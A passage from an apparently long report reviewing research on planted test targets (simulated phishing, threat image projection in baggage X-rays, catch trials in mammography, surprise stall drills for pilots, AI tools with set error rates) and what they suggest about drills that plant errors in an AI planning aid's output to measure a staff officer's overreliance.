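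Counting false reports would still miss the genuine emails that people ignore without reporting. To count those, an organisation could send genuine requests that look slightly unusual and record how many go unanswered. The equivalent for the officer would be a sound plan with an unusual route.

### Did colleagues give the test away?

Click rates also mislead if employees recognise the fakes as tests or warn one another. Employees in both the ETH and San Diego trials knew that their employer sometimes sent simulated attacks, though not when. There is little direct evidence that they recognised the tests. A report of a simulated email doesn't show whether the employee thought it was an attack or an exercise, and the later ETH study found misunderstanding as well as suspicion. Some employees may not have realised they were being tested.

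Rozema and Davis looked at whether someone reported an email before others clicked on it. They grouped the results by email and type of training, and a report came first in 36 to 55 per cent of the combinations. They interpret this as a sign of collective resilience. But if an email got as many reports as clicks, at about the same speed, a report would come first half the time by chance, even if employees never spoke to each other. An early report lets the security team warn people, but the order of events doesn't show that anybody received a warning.

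A trial's design affects how much word of mouth can distort its results. The ETH team's partner company sent its emails at random times, so a colleague's warning would often come too early or too late to help. The San Diego hospital sent each round on roughly one day a month, using one to four different emails, which made it easier for staff to discuss them. Trained employees could also have alerted untrained ones, making the training look less effective than it was. One planned simulation in the ETH trial, a fake message from the chief executive, caused so much confusion that the company cancelled it.

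### How far an inbox resembles an AI aid

Employees and the officer both look for rare bad items among many good ones, under time pressure and with patchy feedback. Planted phishing emails also arrive unannounced during real work. Reliance drills, which secretly degrade an AI system's output, borrow from them for that reason. The field trials suggest that such a drill would teach little if it gave feedback only to the people who failed, in a form they could close after a few seconds.

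Phishers choose their disguises and change them when people learn to recognize them. A planning aid's errors aren't designed to fool the officer, so they may follow stable patterns, such as mistakes caused by outdated bridge data, that a course could teach. A software update can change those patterns, and some AI errors are very persuasive, but nobody is selecting errors that fooled earlier officers. Training that improves skill could therefore work better for an AI aid than it has for phishing.

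Doing nothing also has a different effect in a phishing test than in planning. An employee who ignores an email is safe from that attack, and if the message was genuine, the sender will often write again. The officer has to deliver a plan. If she rejects the one in front of her, she must repair it or write another, so when she is tired or distracted, the easiest thing to do is sign it. Inattention can therefore lower the click rate in a phishing test, but it raises overreliance on a planner. Even a well-measured fall in clicks would not show that the same training makes people better at overriding bad advice.

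## Planted targets in baggage and breast screening

Airports plant false targets far more often than employers plant phishing emails. A screener who searches X-ray images of cabin bags may see a planted weapon in one bag out of fifty, on every shift, for as long as she has the job. Psychologists call this a probe trial or catch trial, meaning a known target inserted among real cases and usually followed by feedback. Some have also proposed probe trials for breast screening. Unlike the staff officer, who had to adjust to an aid that rarely fails once her course ended, a screener never has to make that adjustment because the planting doesn't stop.

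### How a threat gets into a harmless bag

Airports plant images of weapons in baggage X-rays using threat image projection, a function of the X-ray machine. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes how it works for cabin bags. As a passenger's bag goes through, the software sometimes adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb in a random position. The screener has a limited time to respond. If she reports a threat in a bag with an added image, she immediately sees a message that it was a projection. If she passes the bag or runs out of time, she sees a message that she missed one. She also sees a message if she reports a threat in a bag with no added image.

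Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe what happens next at one European airport. After a projection, the screener examines the same image again without the added item, because the passenger's own belongings still need checking. If the software added nothing, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive.

Screeners of checked luggage often can't see the bags themselves, so the software can show them a stored image of an entire bag that isn't there. Screeners of cabin luggage would notice that the image didn't match the bag in front of them.

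Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin screeners saw one projection for every 50 bags, and their checked-luggage screeners saw one for every 30. Buser and colleagues report that projections usually appear in 1 to 4 per cent of cabin bags, and appeared in 2.9 per cent at the airport they studied. These rates are far higher than the frequency of real bombs, but psychologists would still call them low. At 2 per cent prevalence, Wolfe's untrained participants missed nearly half the weapons. Professional screeners miss a much smaller share of projections, though their training and task are different.

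The projections train screeners by showing them weapons they would otherwise hardly ever see. They also let managers measure performance, and they are supposed to keep screeners alert, though evidence for this is limited. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mention research in which airports that adopted the system detected more threats than airports that hadn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. The two groups of airports may have differed in other ways. Becker and colleagues add that performance data from the system are classified, so outsiders can hardly tell whether one projection in 50 bags works better than one in 200.

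Constant planting also gives screeners good reason to think that an apparent bomb is probably planted. If real bombs turned up in one bag in ten million and the system projected a threat into every fiftieth bag, screeners would see 200,000 planted threats for each real bomb. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see projected threats may then assume a bag is safe when the system reports that it added nothing. If they have seen a convincing threat, that message should worry them more, because it rules out by far the most likely explanation, that the threat was planted. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests, in which auditors try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, partly so that screeners keep expecting threats that are not projections.

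### What a hit rate measures

European Union rules require extra training for screeners who find too few projections, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores, so it matters whether the scores reflect how well screeners detect threats. Buser and colleagues compared 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners over four years with the results of 1,184 covert tests. Screeners whose hit rate on projections was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of passing a covert test.

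But screeners found 79 per cent of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the projections. A screener who finds 90 per cent of planted threats may therefore not find 90 per cent of real ones. Other checkpoints may do far worse than this airport. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates among baggage screeners as high as 95 per cent.

Hit rates on projections rose during the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have begun to recognise the images. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 threat images each, and the average screener saw 345 projections every six months, or about 2,760 over the four years. Although the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year, screeners must have seen many of them more than once.

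A planting rate high enough to keep staff alert may be much too low for judging them individually. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 projections per screener for a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener. If 2.9 per cent of bags contain a projection, a screener must check about 3,400 bags to see 100 of them. The officer reviews ten plans a day, so at the same rate her headquarters would need nearly a year and a half to score her with a reliability of 0.7.

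A screener can also achieve a high hit rate through a low criterion, meaning a readiness to raise alarms. Among Hofer and Schwaninger's 333 cabin screeners, alarm rates on bags without a projection ranged from 0 to 19 per cent. A screener at the top of that range will find many planted weapons without being especially good at recognising them. However, the cabin system cannot count false alarms properly, because it records an alarm on a real knife in the same way as one on a harmless umbrella. Buser and colleagues point out that many of these alarms concern prohibited items such as large bottles of liquid.

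The checked-luggage system solved this problem by also planting harmless bags. Half of its stored pictures showed bags with a bomb, and the other half showed the same bags without one, so any alarm on a picture without a bomb was certainly false. A headquarters could do the same for its planners by slipping in plans that experts have already found sound and recording how often officers send them back.

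### Bombs at the wrong angle

Planted threats lose much of their value if they look planted. Screeners have told researchers that they recognise some projections because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projections in a study of one European airport, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* The screeners judged that in 17 per cent of the projections the threat seemed to pass through another object, as when a bomb was embedded in the solid heel of a shoe, and that in 15 per cent it lay at an odd angle to everything around it. They also judged 26 per cent to be unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. About a third of the projections had at least one of these faults.

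In trays of loose belongings, 65 per cent of projections looked unrealistic in some way, compared with 8 per cent in suitcases, backpacks and other bags. The clutter in a bag hides where the added image meets the real one.

A screener who learned to look for odd angles could get good scores and still miss a real bomb. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested how much the faults helped by having 83 other screeners search the same images with and without the planted threats. Threats at odd angles were easier to find, but threats that passed through other objects were not. Screeners may see that a threat passes through another object only after they have noticed the threat.

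The effect was small. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without any misaligned threats, the miss rate at the airport would have risen from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. The estimate depends on a statistical model of how the features of an image affect one another, because nobody assigned the faults at random. But a simpler argument supports it. Only about one projection in six lay at an odd angle, and screeners found 88 per cent of all projections, so they must have found most of them without that clue.

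Easy bags inflated the scores much more. When the researchers left out the least cluttered images, the detection rate fell by about ten percentage points. The software picks bags at random, whereas a smuggler would presumably pick a cluttered one. Planted errors in convoy plans could also be too easy to spot, because an instructor can invent an obvious mistake more quickly than a subtle one.

### New screeners before and after a burst

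The bursts of frequent weapons in Wolfe's 2007 experiments reduced misses among untrained people. Wolfe and colleagues tried a burst on people who had just finished screener training in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013). The new screeners first searched three blocks of simulated bags in which threats were rare, without feedback. In the fourth block, half the bags held a threat, and the screeners got feedback on every answer. In the fifth block, threats were rare again.

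The screeners found more threats during the burst than before it. In the final block, they were still more willing to report a threat, and still found more, than in the first three blocks. So trained people show the prevalence effect too, and the effect of a burst can carry over into later work.

The burst seems to have made the new screeners more skilled as well as more suspicious. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that sensitivity rose in this experiment and in a similar one with cytologists, who examine cell samples for cervical cancer. In Wolfe's 2007 experiment, only the criterion had changed. Chen and Howe's explanation is that rarity reduces sensitivity for only some kinds of image, so a burst can restore it only for those kinds.

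The burst also gave the screeners many examples with feedback, which alone could have taught them what threats look like. Practice in the earlier blocks may have helped too, since everyone did the blocks in the same order. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a high rate from the effect of seeing more weapons. Madhavan and colleagues had the same problem in their first two studies.

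### A proposal for breast screening

Wolfe reports in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that cancer is rare among women screened in North America, at three or four cases per 1,000, and that screening misses 20 to 30 per cent of breast cancers. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. Chen and Howe wanted to know whether the second reader's time would be better used on catch trials. Under their proposal, one radiologist would read each mammogram, along with many extra images that were certain to contain a tumour. Reviewers would then look at whatever that radiologist had marked.

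Chen and Howe tested the idea on young adults with no training in mammography. In the first experiment, participants looked for a faint letter T against visual noise, and an L stood in for a benign tumour. In the second, the target was a pale disc with a fuzzy edge, and a disc with a sharp edge stood in for a benign tumour. Targets appeared in 4 per cent of the ordinary images. The catch trials raised the overall rate to 44 per cent, which works out at five catch images for every seven ordinary ones. Chen and Howe told participants about the catch trials and their purpose, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. Participants received feedback only on the catch trials.

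The table compares the two protocols on the ordinary images. The first four rows give the odds, estimated by resampling the data, that each statement is true.

| | Letters | Simulated tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Catch trials raised the hit rate | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Catch trials raised the false-alarm rate | 6 to 1 | over 1,000 to 1 |
| Catch trials raised sensitivity | 3 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |
| Catch trials made the criterion more lenient | 11 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
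| Time to answer "absent", double reading | 13.5 seconds | 15.2 seconds |
| Time to answer "absent", catch trials | 22.8 seconds | 14.9 seconds |

Participants found more targets with catch trials but also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity did not clearly improve in either experiment. Each experiment had only 14 first readers, so most of these odds are modest (11 to 1 is a probability of about 92 per cent). Only the increase in false alarms on simulated tumours is nearly certain.

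The two protocols also combined people's judgements differently, which complicates the comparison. With double reading, a target counted as found if both readers reported it, or if one did and the reviewer agreed. With catch trials, the single reader had to report it and at least one of two reviewers had to agree. If everyone had judged independently and as before, the second rule would have produced fewer hits and fewer false alarms than the first. Both rose instead, so individual readers probably became more lenient than the totals suggest.

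False alarms nearly tripled, to about 20 per cent, in tests with simulated tumours. The same increase in a clinic would give roughly 130 more women in every 1,000 a false alarm. Even if the new protocol caught every cancer that screening now misses, it would find only about one more per 1,000 women. Chen and Howe judged that this benefit would not justify the extra false alarms and advised against a clinical trial.

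In the experiment with letters, the catch trials also used up all the time that dropping the second reader was meant to save. Two readers together spent 27 seconds on an empty image. One reader under the new protocol spent 22.8 seconds, and the catch trials, spread across the images, added at least five or six seconds to each.

Telling people about the catch trials did not stop the shift, nor should it have, because they had no false belief for an explanation to correct. Unlike the officer who leaves her course and wrongly expects one in five of the plans on her desk to be bad, Chen and Howe's participants were not mistaken. They could not tell a catch trial from an ordinary image until they had answered, so any image they saw had a 44 per cent chance of containing a target. A lenient criterion was the best one for answering correctly across the whole stream. It was wrong only for the ordinary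 images, which are the only ones that matter to patients. An employer who rewards staff for finding planted targets gives them another reason to use the criterion that suits the whole stream.

### Fifty probes among 250 displays

Becker and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result ten years later. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls on a plain white background. Each student did one block of 250 displays, a tenth of which held a T, and another block that added 50 trials with feedback to the same mix. About half the students got the added trials in a single burst, with a T in half the displays. The other students got them scattered through the block, with a T in every display. After each added trial, the display stayed on screen for three seconds, with any T circled in red.

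Both methods improved detection of the ordinary targets by about the same amount, and neither measurably raised false alarms. Scattered probes are easier to fit into a working day than a burst, and managers can also use them to see when someone's performance is slipping. The students became slower to declare a display empty, taking 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76.

The second experiment tested whether probes help people find targets that look different from the probes. Its 160 participants looked for either a T or an O, each of which appeared in a tenth of the ordinary displays. When all 50 probes contained the same letter, detection of that letter improved more than in any other condition, but detection of the other letter didn't improve. Detection improved slightly for a letter that appeared in ten of the 50 probes.

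An eye-tracking experiment with 32 people suggested why. The hit rate rose from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent with probes, mainly because participants were less likely to overlook a target completely. When most of the probes were Os, people looked first at the Qs, which resemble an O, and only later at the Ls, but they did not look at more items overall.

Wolfe's 2007 experiments fit this pattern. As Chen and Howe describe them, frequent tools of one kind helped people find a rarer tool, but a water bottle that appeared in 44 per cent of displays did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1 per cent. The probes need not be exact copies, since the guns and knives in Wolfe's bursts differed from those in the rest of the task. Becker and colleagues think a varied set of weapons might make people better at finding weapons in general, though nobody has tested this with probe trials. They also doubt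 that an airport could project every kind of threat often enough.

This agrees with the Berlin finding that people learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. If a headquarters planted only wrong fuel figures, the officer would probably check the fuel tables first and be no better at noticing a weak bridge. The results with letters gave no clear sign that she would get worse at it. But participants searched only one small display at a time, whereas an officer who runs out of time after checking the fuel tables may never get to the bridges.

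In the fourth experiment, Becker and colleagues tested whether probes work because they make targets seem more common or because they come with feedback. They gave 81 people the same mixture of probes, four-fifths of which contained one of the two letters, but gave feedback to only about half of the participants. Across both groups, the hit rate for the frequently probed letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent. The improvement appeared even without feedback and was not reliably larger with it. They conclude that probes help mainly by making targets seem more common, but they inferred this from the results and did not ask participants how common they thought the targets were.

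Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because the group that received it found more targets overall. This supports feedback less than it seems to, because the group's advantage did not differ reliably between the block with probes and the block without them, in which nobody got feedback. The feedback may have carried over for people who did the probe block first, but the two groups may also have differed from the start. The other reason is more convincing. People missed about 30 per cent of the probes, and a missed probe can't make targets seem more common unless feedback points it out.

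### Did the probes change the criterion?

Chen and Howe found more false alarms with planted targets, but Becker and colleagues did not. Much of the disagreement may come from the low false-alarm rates in Becker's study, which were around 1 per cent. An L on a white background is hard to mistake for a T. As Skinner and Giesbrecht warned about vigilance experiments, a change of criterion is hard to detect at such low rates.

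The eye-tracking results can be used to estimate how much false alarms would have risen if the probes had changed only participants' criterion. If participants began with 68 per cent hits and 1 per cent false alarms, false alarms would have risen to about 1.8 per cent by the time hits reached 75.6 per cent. Each person saw 120 empty displays in a block, so this would be about one extra false alarm per person, which an experiment with 32 people could easily fail to detect. Becker and colleagues accept that they could not calculate sensitivity or criterion in the usual way, although they think sensitivity probably improved.

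Their eye-tracking data offer some independent support for that view. A more lenient criterion should make people less likely to look straight at a target and reject it. These errors did not change reliably, but people looked at the target more often. In signal detection terms, looking in better places provides better evidence, which raises sensitivity.

The tasks also differed in what made them hard. Becker's participants would usually recognise a T once they looked at it, so their main problem was knowing where to look. In Chen and Howe's second experiment, the background often resembled a tumour, so participants had to decide whether a pale patch was a target or noise. Planted targets might improve search in the first kind of task but make people more inclined to report a target in the second. Chen and Howe's results are consistent with this, since the evidence for extra false alarms was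 much stronger with the simulated tumours than with the letters.

The studies also differed greatly in how much they planted. Becker's scattered probes raised the share of displays with a target from 10 to 25 per cent, tripling the odds. Chen and Howe's catch trials raised it from 4 to 44 per cent, multiplying the odds by 19. Signal detection theory predicts a much larger shift in criterion from the second change. Nobody has yet tested several planting rates on a task that produces enough false alarms to measure the shift.

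Reviewing a convoy plan involves both kinds of difficulty. The officer must choose which tables to open, and she may then have to decide whether an odd figure is an error or the result of unusual terrain. Planted errors might lead her to the right tables but also make her too quick to object to what she finds there.

### A cost that recurs

After a course, a trainee's expectations can return to normal. Wolfe's skin-lesion study still found effects after a day or more, and the full return may take longer. An organisation that plants targets during routine work deliberately prevents this return, because it wants staff to behave as if targets were common. It therefore accepts the drawbacks of that behaviour for as long as the planting continues.

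The probes themselves add work. Becker's 50 probes increased the number of displays by a fifth. Participants also spent 5 to 8 per cent longer on the empty displays in three of the four experiments. Any extra false alarms would be a further drawback.

In the officer's earlier case, a wrong plan does as much harm as twenty checks, so checking is worthwhile only when more than 5 per cent of plans are wrong. The ideal learner who took the forty-plan course checks needlessly for 173 plans before stopping, which wastes about 92 hours. If her headquarters instead plants an error in one plan in ten indefinitely, about 11 per cent of the plans she sees are bad, and she keeps checking everything. Over 2,000 real plans, or roughly a year's work, she wastes more than 1,000 hours.

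If errors were planted at the airport's rate of one in fifty, about 3 per cent of the plans she saw would be wrong. This is below the threshold, so an ideal officer would go on signing plans unchecked, and the planted errors would neither improve nor worsen her decisions. However, if a wrong plan did enough harm to justify 200 checks, she ought to check every plan even at the true rate of 1 per cent. She might then stop checking after months without finding an error. One planted error a week might be enough to keep her checking, and the extra checks would be worth the effort.

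Someone would also have to correct each planted error in time. A false bridge limit stays in the plan until someone does, whereas a projected bomb exists only on the screen and disappears once the screener has answered.

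## Pilots and radiologists who know they are being tested

Matching the rate of planted errors to the real error rate would not stop the officer from behaving differently when she expects a test. Researchers in aviation and breast screening have compared how the same professionals perform when they know about a test and when they don't. Pilots did much better when they knew what was coming, but in one study radiologists did worse in a test than at work.

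### Emergencies in familiar and unfamiliar forms

Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and they usually know in advance what form the emergency will take. In 2013 Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams published a study of how well this practice prepares pilots for emergencies that arise in other ways. They tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise* (Kinney, 2018) lists the three events they used: an engine failure on take-off, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

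All 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies took the form they had practised. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, and some couldn't identify the emergency. Casner blames drills in which people know "exactly what's coming and when". Geven adds that pilots have to learn to recognise the various forms an emergency can take, and that ordinary drills don't let them practise this.

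An examiner who saw only the familiar emergencies would have passed everyone. But the unfamiliar versions changed two things at once. The pilots didn't know what was coming, and the emergency looked different from the one in training. Kinney also criticizes the experimenters for saying they weren't assessing personal skill, which may have made pilots try less hard. Another of Kinney's criticisms is that each pilot flew with a colleague who was working for the experimenters and acted only on request, whereas real crews solve emergencies together. A passive colleague probably matters most when the emergency is confusing, so this could have widened the gap between the familiar and unfamiliar versions.

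### The same stall, announced and unannounced

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, kept the emergency the same and changed what the pilots expected. The 20 airline pilots averaged about 7,000 flying hours. They first reviewed the standard stall recovery, which begins with disconnecting the automatic controls and pushing the nose down, and practised it in the simulator.

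Each pilot then faced the same stall in two flights, whose order varied. In one flight, the experimenters said the stall would come as the aircraft crossed a river. In the other, the pilots believed that the stall exercises were over and that a study of motion illusions had begun. Just as the stall started, the experimenters asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale displayed beside the throttle.

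| | Stall announced | Stall unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed down enough, and for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average time to first response | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |

No pilot met more of the four criteria in the unannounced stall than in the announced one. All of them still recovered safely, but they lost about 185 feet more altitude on average in the unannounced stall.

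The sickness scale may explain much of the delay, because it drew the pilots' eyes away from their instruments. It could also explain some of the other failures. The simulated aircraft tended to drop one wing if the pilot was slow to act, and a pilot who corrected the roll sharply while pushing the nose down failed the second criterion. A two-second delay therefore made the correct sequence harder to follow. The pilots found the distraction realistic, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of surprise.

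Pilots also said that believing a new phase had begun took them out of "performance mode". They were still in a simulator, wearing sensors, while experimenters recorded every movement of the controls. They knew they were being watched but were wrong about what the experimenters wanted to see. An officer who knows her software logs everything might relax in the same way once she thinks an exercise is over.

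*An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, a larger study run mainly to compare simulator models, supports the same conclusion. Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues told 45 airline pilots that they were on a familiarisation flight and would have to abandon their landing at 480 feet. At 2,100 feet, a severe tailwind built up within five seconds and stalled the aircraft. Fewer than a quarter of the pilots strictly followed the recovery procedure from their briefing, and fewer than half kept the nose down until the stall warning stopped.

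Kinney compares the 22 per cent of pilots who followed the stall recovery procedure when surprised with the 73 per cent who got it right at the first attempt when the stall was announced. The gap probably exaggerates the effect of surprise, because the surprise flight seems to have come before the pilots practised. The procedure had also recently replaced one that emphasised adding thrust to lose as little height as possible, and some surprised pilots may have fallen back on the old habit.

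These experiments provide little evidence about excessive caution. A pilot who expects an engine failure might abandon a safe take-off, but the researchers couldn't have measured this because every flight they scored contained an emergency.

### Radiologists who did better at work

In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. The radiologists decided whether to recommend further tests for each woman. Gur and colleagues compared these decisions with those made in the clinic about the same images.

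In the clinic, the radiologists performed better on average and differed less from one another. With nine radiologists and a p-value of 0.035, the evidence for the average difference is moderate. If the result is right, an exercise can make competent people look worse than they are.

The test differed from the clinic in several ways besides the radiologists' knowledge that they were being tested. It contained a much higher share of abnormal images. No patient's care depended on the answers, which may have made the radiologists less careful. They may also have worked at a different pace without a clinic's daily list to finish. *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013) reports that the radiologists in Gur's study could use computer-aided diagnosis, software that helps them interpret images, only in the clinic. Not having it during the test could by itself have lowered their scores.

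The higher share of cancers is a less obvious explanation for worse performance, because it should mainly have shifted the radiologists' criterion.

Soh and colleagues tried to keep the equipment and information the same as in ordinary screening. They gave each of ten expert readers 200 examinations that the reader had reported in the previous five years. About 10 per cent showed cancer, compared with roughly 0.7 per cent in ordinary screening. This time the readers did slightly better in the test, apparently because they found more cancers, but neither the difference in cancers found nor the difference in healthy breasts correctly cleared was statistically significant.

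However, Soh and colleagues' choice of cases would favour the test even if nothing else had changed. They aimed to include ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, which fixes the clinical detection rate at 50 per cent. Some of those misses were probably lapses that the reader wouldn't repeat. A reader who normally finds more than half of cancers should therefore score above 50 per cent on a second reading under identical conditions. When five other experts read one of these sets, they found 70 per cent of the cancers. A set mostly of cancers that readers had found would instead make the test look harder than the clinic.

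Soh and colleagues also measured the consistency of decisions on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement between clinic and test was 0.72 or 0.73 when readers could see each woman's earlier mammograms, as they could in the clinic. The five other experts, who read the same set twice under test conditions, scored 0.77. Most of the disagreement between clinic and test may therefore arise because people don't always judge the same image the same way twice.

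Where people take a test may have little effect on how they perform. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 readings of mammogram test sets at workshops with 237 at radiologists' own workplaces, and found no overall difference in performance. Both groups knew they were taking a test. So moving the officer's exercise from a classroom to her own desk may not make her behave as she does on an ordinary day.

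### Four ways a test can change behaviour

The pilots' and radiologists' results are compatible because knowing about a test can change behaviour in several ways, some of which lower the score. The table applies four of these to the officer.

| What changes in an exercise | Result that would identify it | How it distorts her score |
|---|---|---|
| She expects more errors | When she learns that errors are rare, she catches fewer bad plans and also rejects fewer good ones, even while someone watches | Flatters her on bad plans, makes her look worse on good ones |
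| She tries harder because someone is watching | At the same expected error rate, she takes longer and tells good plans from bad ones better when observed | Flatters her on both |
| She recognises the instructor's typical errors | She catches them more often than equally difficult errors from another source, without rejecting more good plans | Flatters her on bad plans |
| She has rehearsed the response | She notices familiar and unfamiliar errors equally fast, but repairs the familiar ones better | Flatters her on repairs |

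When trainees expect more errors than usual, their instructor can misjudge which problem to fix. In the earlier signal detection example, the officer used a criterion that suited the course and rejected most good plans. At headquarters, she would use a criterion suited to rare errors and sign most of the bad plans. An instructor who assumed that she worked the same way in both places would worry about the rejected good plans instead of the bad plans she would sign.

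Knowing they are being tested can also make people put in less effort. They will probably work harder than on a normal day if their promotion depends on the exercise, but may work less hard if they regard it as a formality. Gur's radiologists might have regarded it that way. To find out which effect applies, an instructor would have to compare observed and unobserved work while keeping the expected error rate the same.

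Trainees may learn to recognize typical planted errors, just as baggage screeners may learn to spot badly aligned weapons in baggage images and employees may learn to spot simulated phishing emails. Inside Science, a science news service, reports that pilots in simulator training can often guess what will happen because the simulation follows a pattern. An instructor could test whether trainees recognize planted errors by mixing real failures from the planner's records with invented ones of similar difficulty.

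Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation for the result of Landman's first experiment, because the stall was the same in both flights and the pilots had just practised the response. They therefore did worse because of what they expected or where they were looking. In Casner's experiment, the emergencies took an unfamiliar form, which could have made them harder both to recognise and to respond to.

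A later experiment by Landman's group, which Inside Science also covered, gives better evidence about rehearsal. Twenty airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft that most of them hardly knew. Ten knew before each flight what would fail and how to respond, and repeated each exercise several times before moving on. The other ten usually knew only that something would fail, and the type of failure, its timing and the wind varied.

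All the pilots then took off from a different airport, lost power in one engine and later lost most of their rudder control. Nine of the ten who had trained with unpredictable failures landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had trained with predictable ones. Even with groups this small, a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Yet among the pilots who identified the engine failure aloud, the two groups took about the same time to do so, 22 and 20.5 seconds. The first group apparently did better because they understood the problem and dealt with it better, as one would expect if predictable practice had taught the others a fixed response.

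Every practice flight in both groups contained a failure, so the injection rate was 100 per cent. The benefit came from varying the failures, so trainers could get it without planting more of them. The benefit also seems to have been specific to the kind of problem practised. The two groups performed about equally when the airspeed indicator gave a false reading, a failure neither group had practised. The experimenters tested everyone in the same session as the practice, so the result doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

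None of these experiments asked people to accept or reject an AI's advice. Pilots also get warnings and shaking controls when a plane stalls, whereas a wrong fuel figure may look normal. Expectation could matter even more for the officer, because it determines whether she looks for the error at all.

### Surprise, variety and exercises with nothing planted

Casner recommends varying emergencies and sometimes taking people by surprise. Trainees then lose the advantage of knowing when an emergency will come, but surprising them often requires deception. Landman's and Schroeder's groups both misled their pilots about the purpose of a flight, and Landman's first experiment excluded pilots who had taken part in similar studies. An instructor with the same trainees all year can't keep doing this, because after one false briefing they may doubt the next. Telling them that a drill could come at any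 time is more honest, but it spreads some of the suspicion to ordinary days. In a simulator this poses almost no safety risk, unlike in real work.

Instructors can vary the errors without deceiving trainees, who can know that the errors will differ. Varying them takes instructors more time and makes scores harder to compare, because trainees may face different problems. It can also make training look less successful than it is. In Landman's later experiment, the pilots who trained with unpredictable failures took longer to identify them during practice. An examiner who graded only the practice would therefore have preferred training with predictable failures, even though it left most pilots unable to land on the runway.

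Neither remedy helps much if every exercise contains an error. Suppose each exercise has ten plans, exactly one of them bad, and the officer knows this. The first plan has a 10 per cent chance of being bad. If she correctly judges the first nine to be sound, she knows the tenth is bad before she opens it. If half the exercises instead contain no planted error, and she knows that too, the chance is 5 per cent for the first plan and rises only to 9 per cent for the tenth after nine sound ones. The average injection rate also falls by half.

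An exercise with no planted errors also serves as a control, because it shows how the officer treats sound plans when she thinks she may be under test. Kinney used flights without an emergency as controls, to record pilots' normal heart rates. If the officer spends 25 minutes on each plan in such an exercise and 10 minutes on similar plans in an ordinary week, the extra 15 minutes can't be a reaction to bad plans in that exercise.

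Those fifteen minutes could still reflect either the expectation of planted errors or the effect of being watched. An instructor could test which by truthfully telling half the trainees that nobody has planted errors, and the other half only that somebody may have. The first group should expect the planner's usual 1 per cent error rate. If they still check more than they do at work, they are probably responding to being watched. If only the second group checks more, the likely cause is the expectation of planted errors.

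The main drawback is less practice, since leaving one day of the officer's five-day course free of planted errors would reduce her examples of failure from ten to eight. Measuring needless objections also takes many plans. An instructor would need about 190 sound plans in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in rejections from 3 to 10 per cent. One officer would take nearly four weeks to review that many. Twenty officers could do it in a day, though the instructor would need somewhat more plans if some officers object far more than others. Measuring how long officers spend checking each plan should reveal a difference sooner, because every plan provides a measurement.

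The comparison also depends on trainees believing what the instructor says. If an instructor planted an error even once after promising there were none, trainees would have reason to expect another in every later exercise.

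## AI assistants with set error rates, and proposed reliance drills

Researchers who study AI assistants can set exactly how often the advice is wrong and record whether people take it. Choosing whether to take advice is much closer to the officer's decision than recovering from a stall is. Some researchers have also changed the error rate partway through, to see whether people who started with a bad aid still distrust it after it improves.

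### Paying to use a tool that has made mistakes

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed. Some participants saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams, such as three boxes in a row, and others saw it fail on the most complex. Participants earned ten cents for each outcome they predicted correctly, and then saw a summary of the tool's record.

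Next they bid to use the tool themselves. For each new diagram, they would win 50 cents if the tool drew it correctly from their own prompt. They named the most they would pay for an attempt, and the software drew a price at random. If the price was no higher than the bid, they paid the price and made the attempt. Under this rule people do best by bidding what they think the attempt is worth, because the bid decides only whether they buy, not what they pay.

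| Failures in ten demonstrations | Average bid | Bid if the tool kept failing at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

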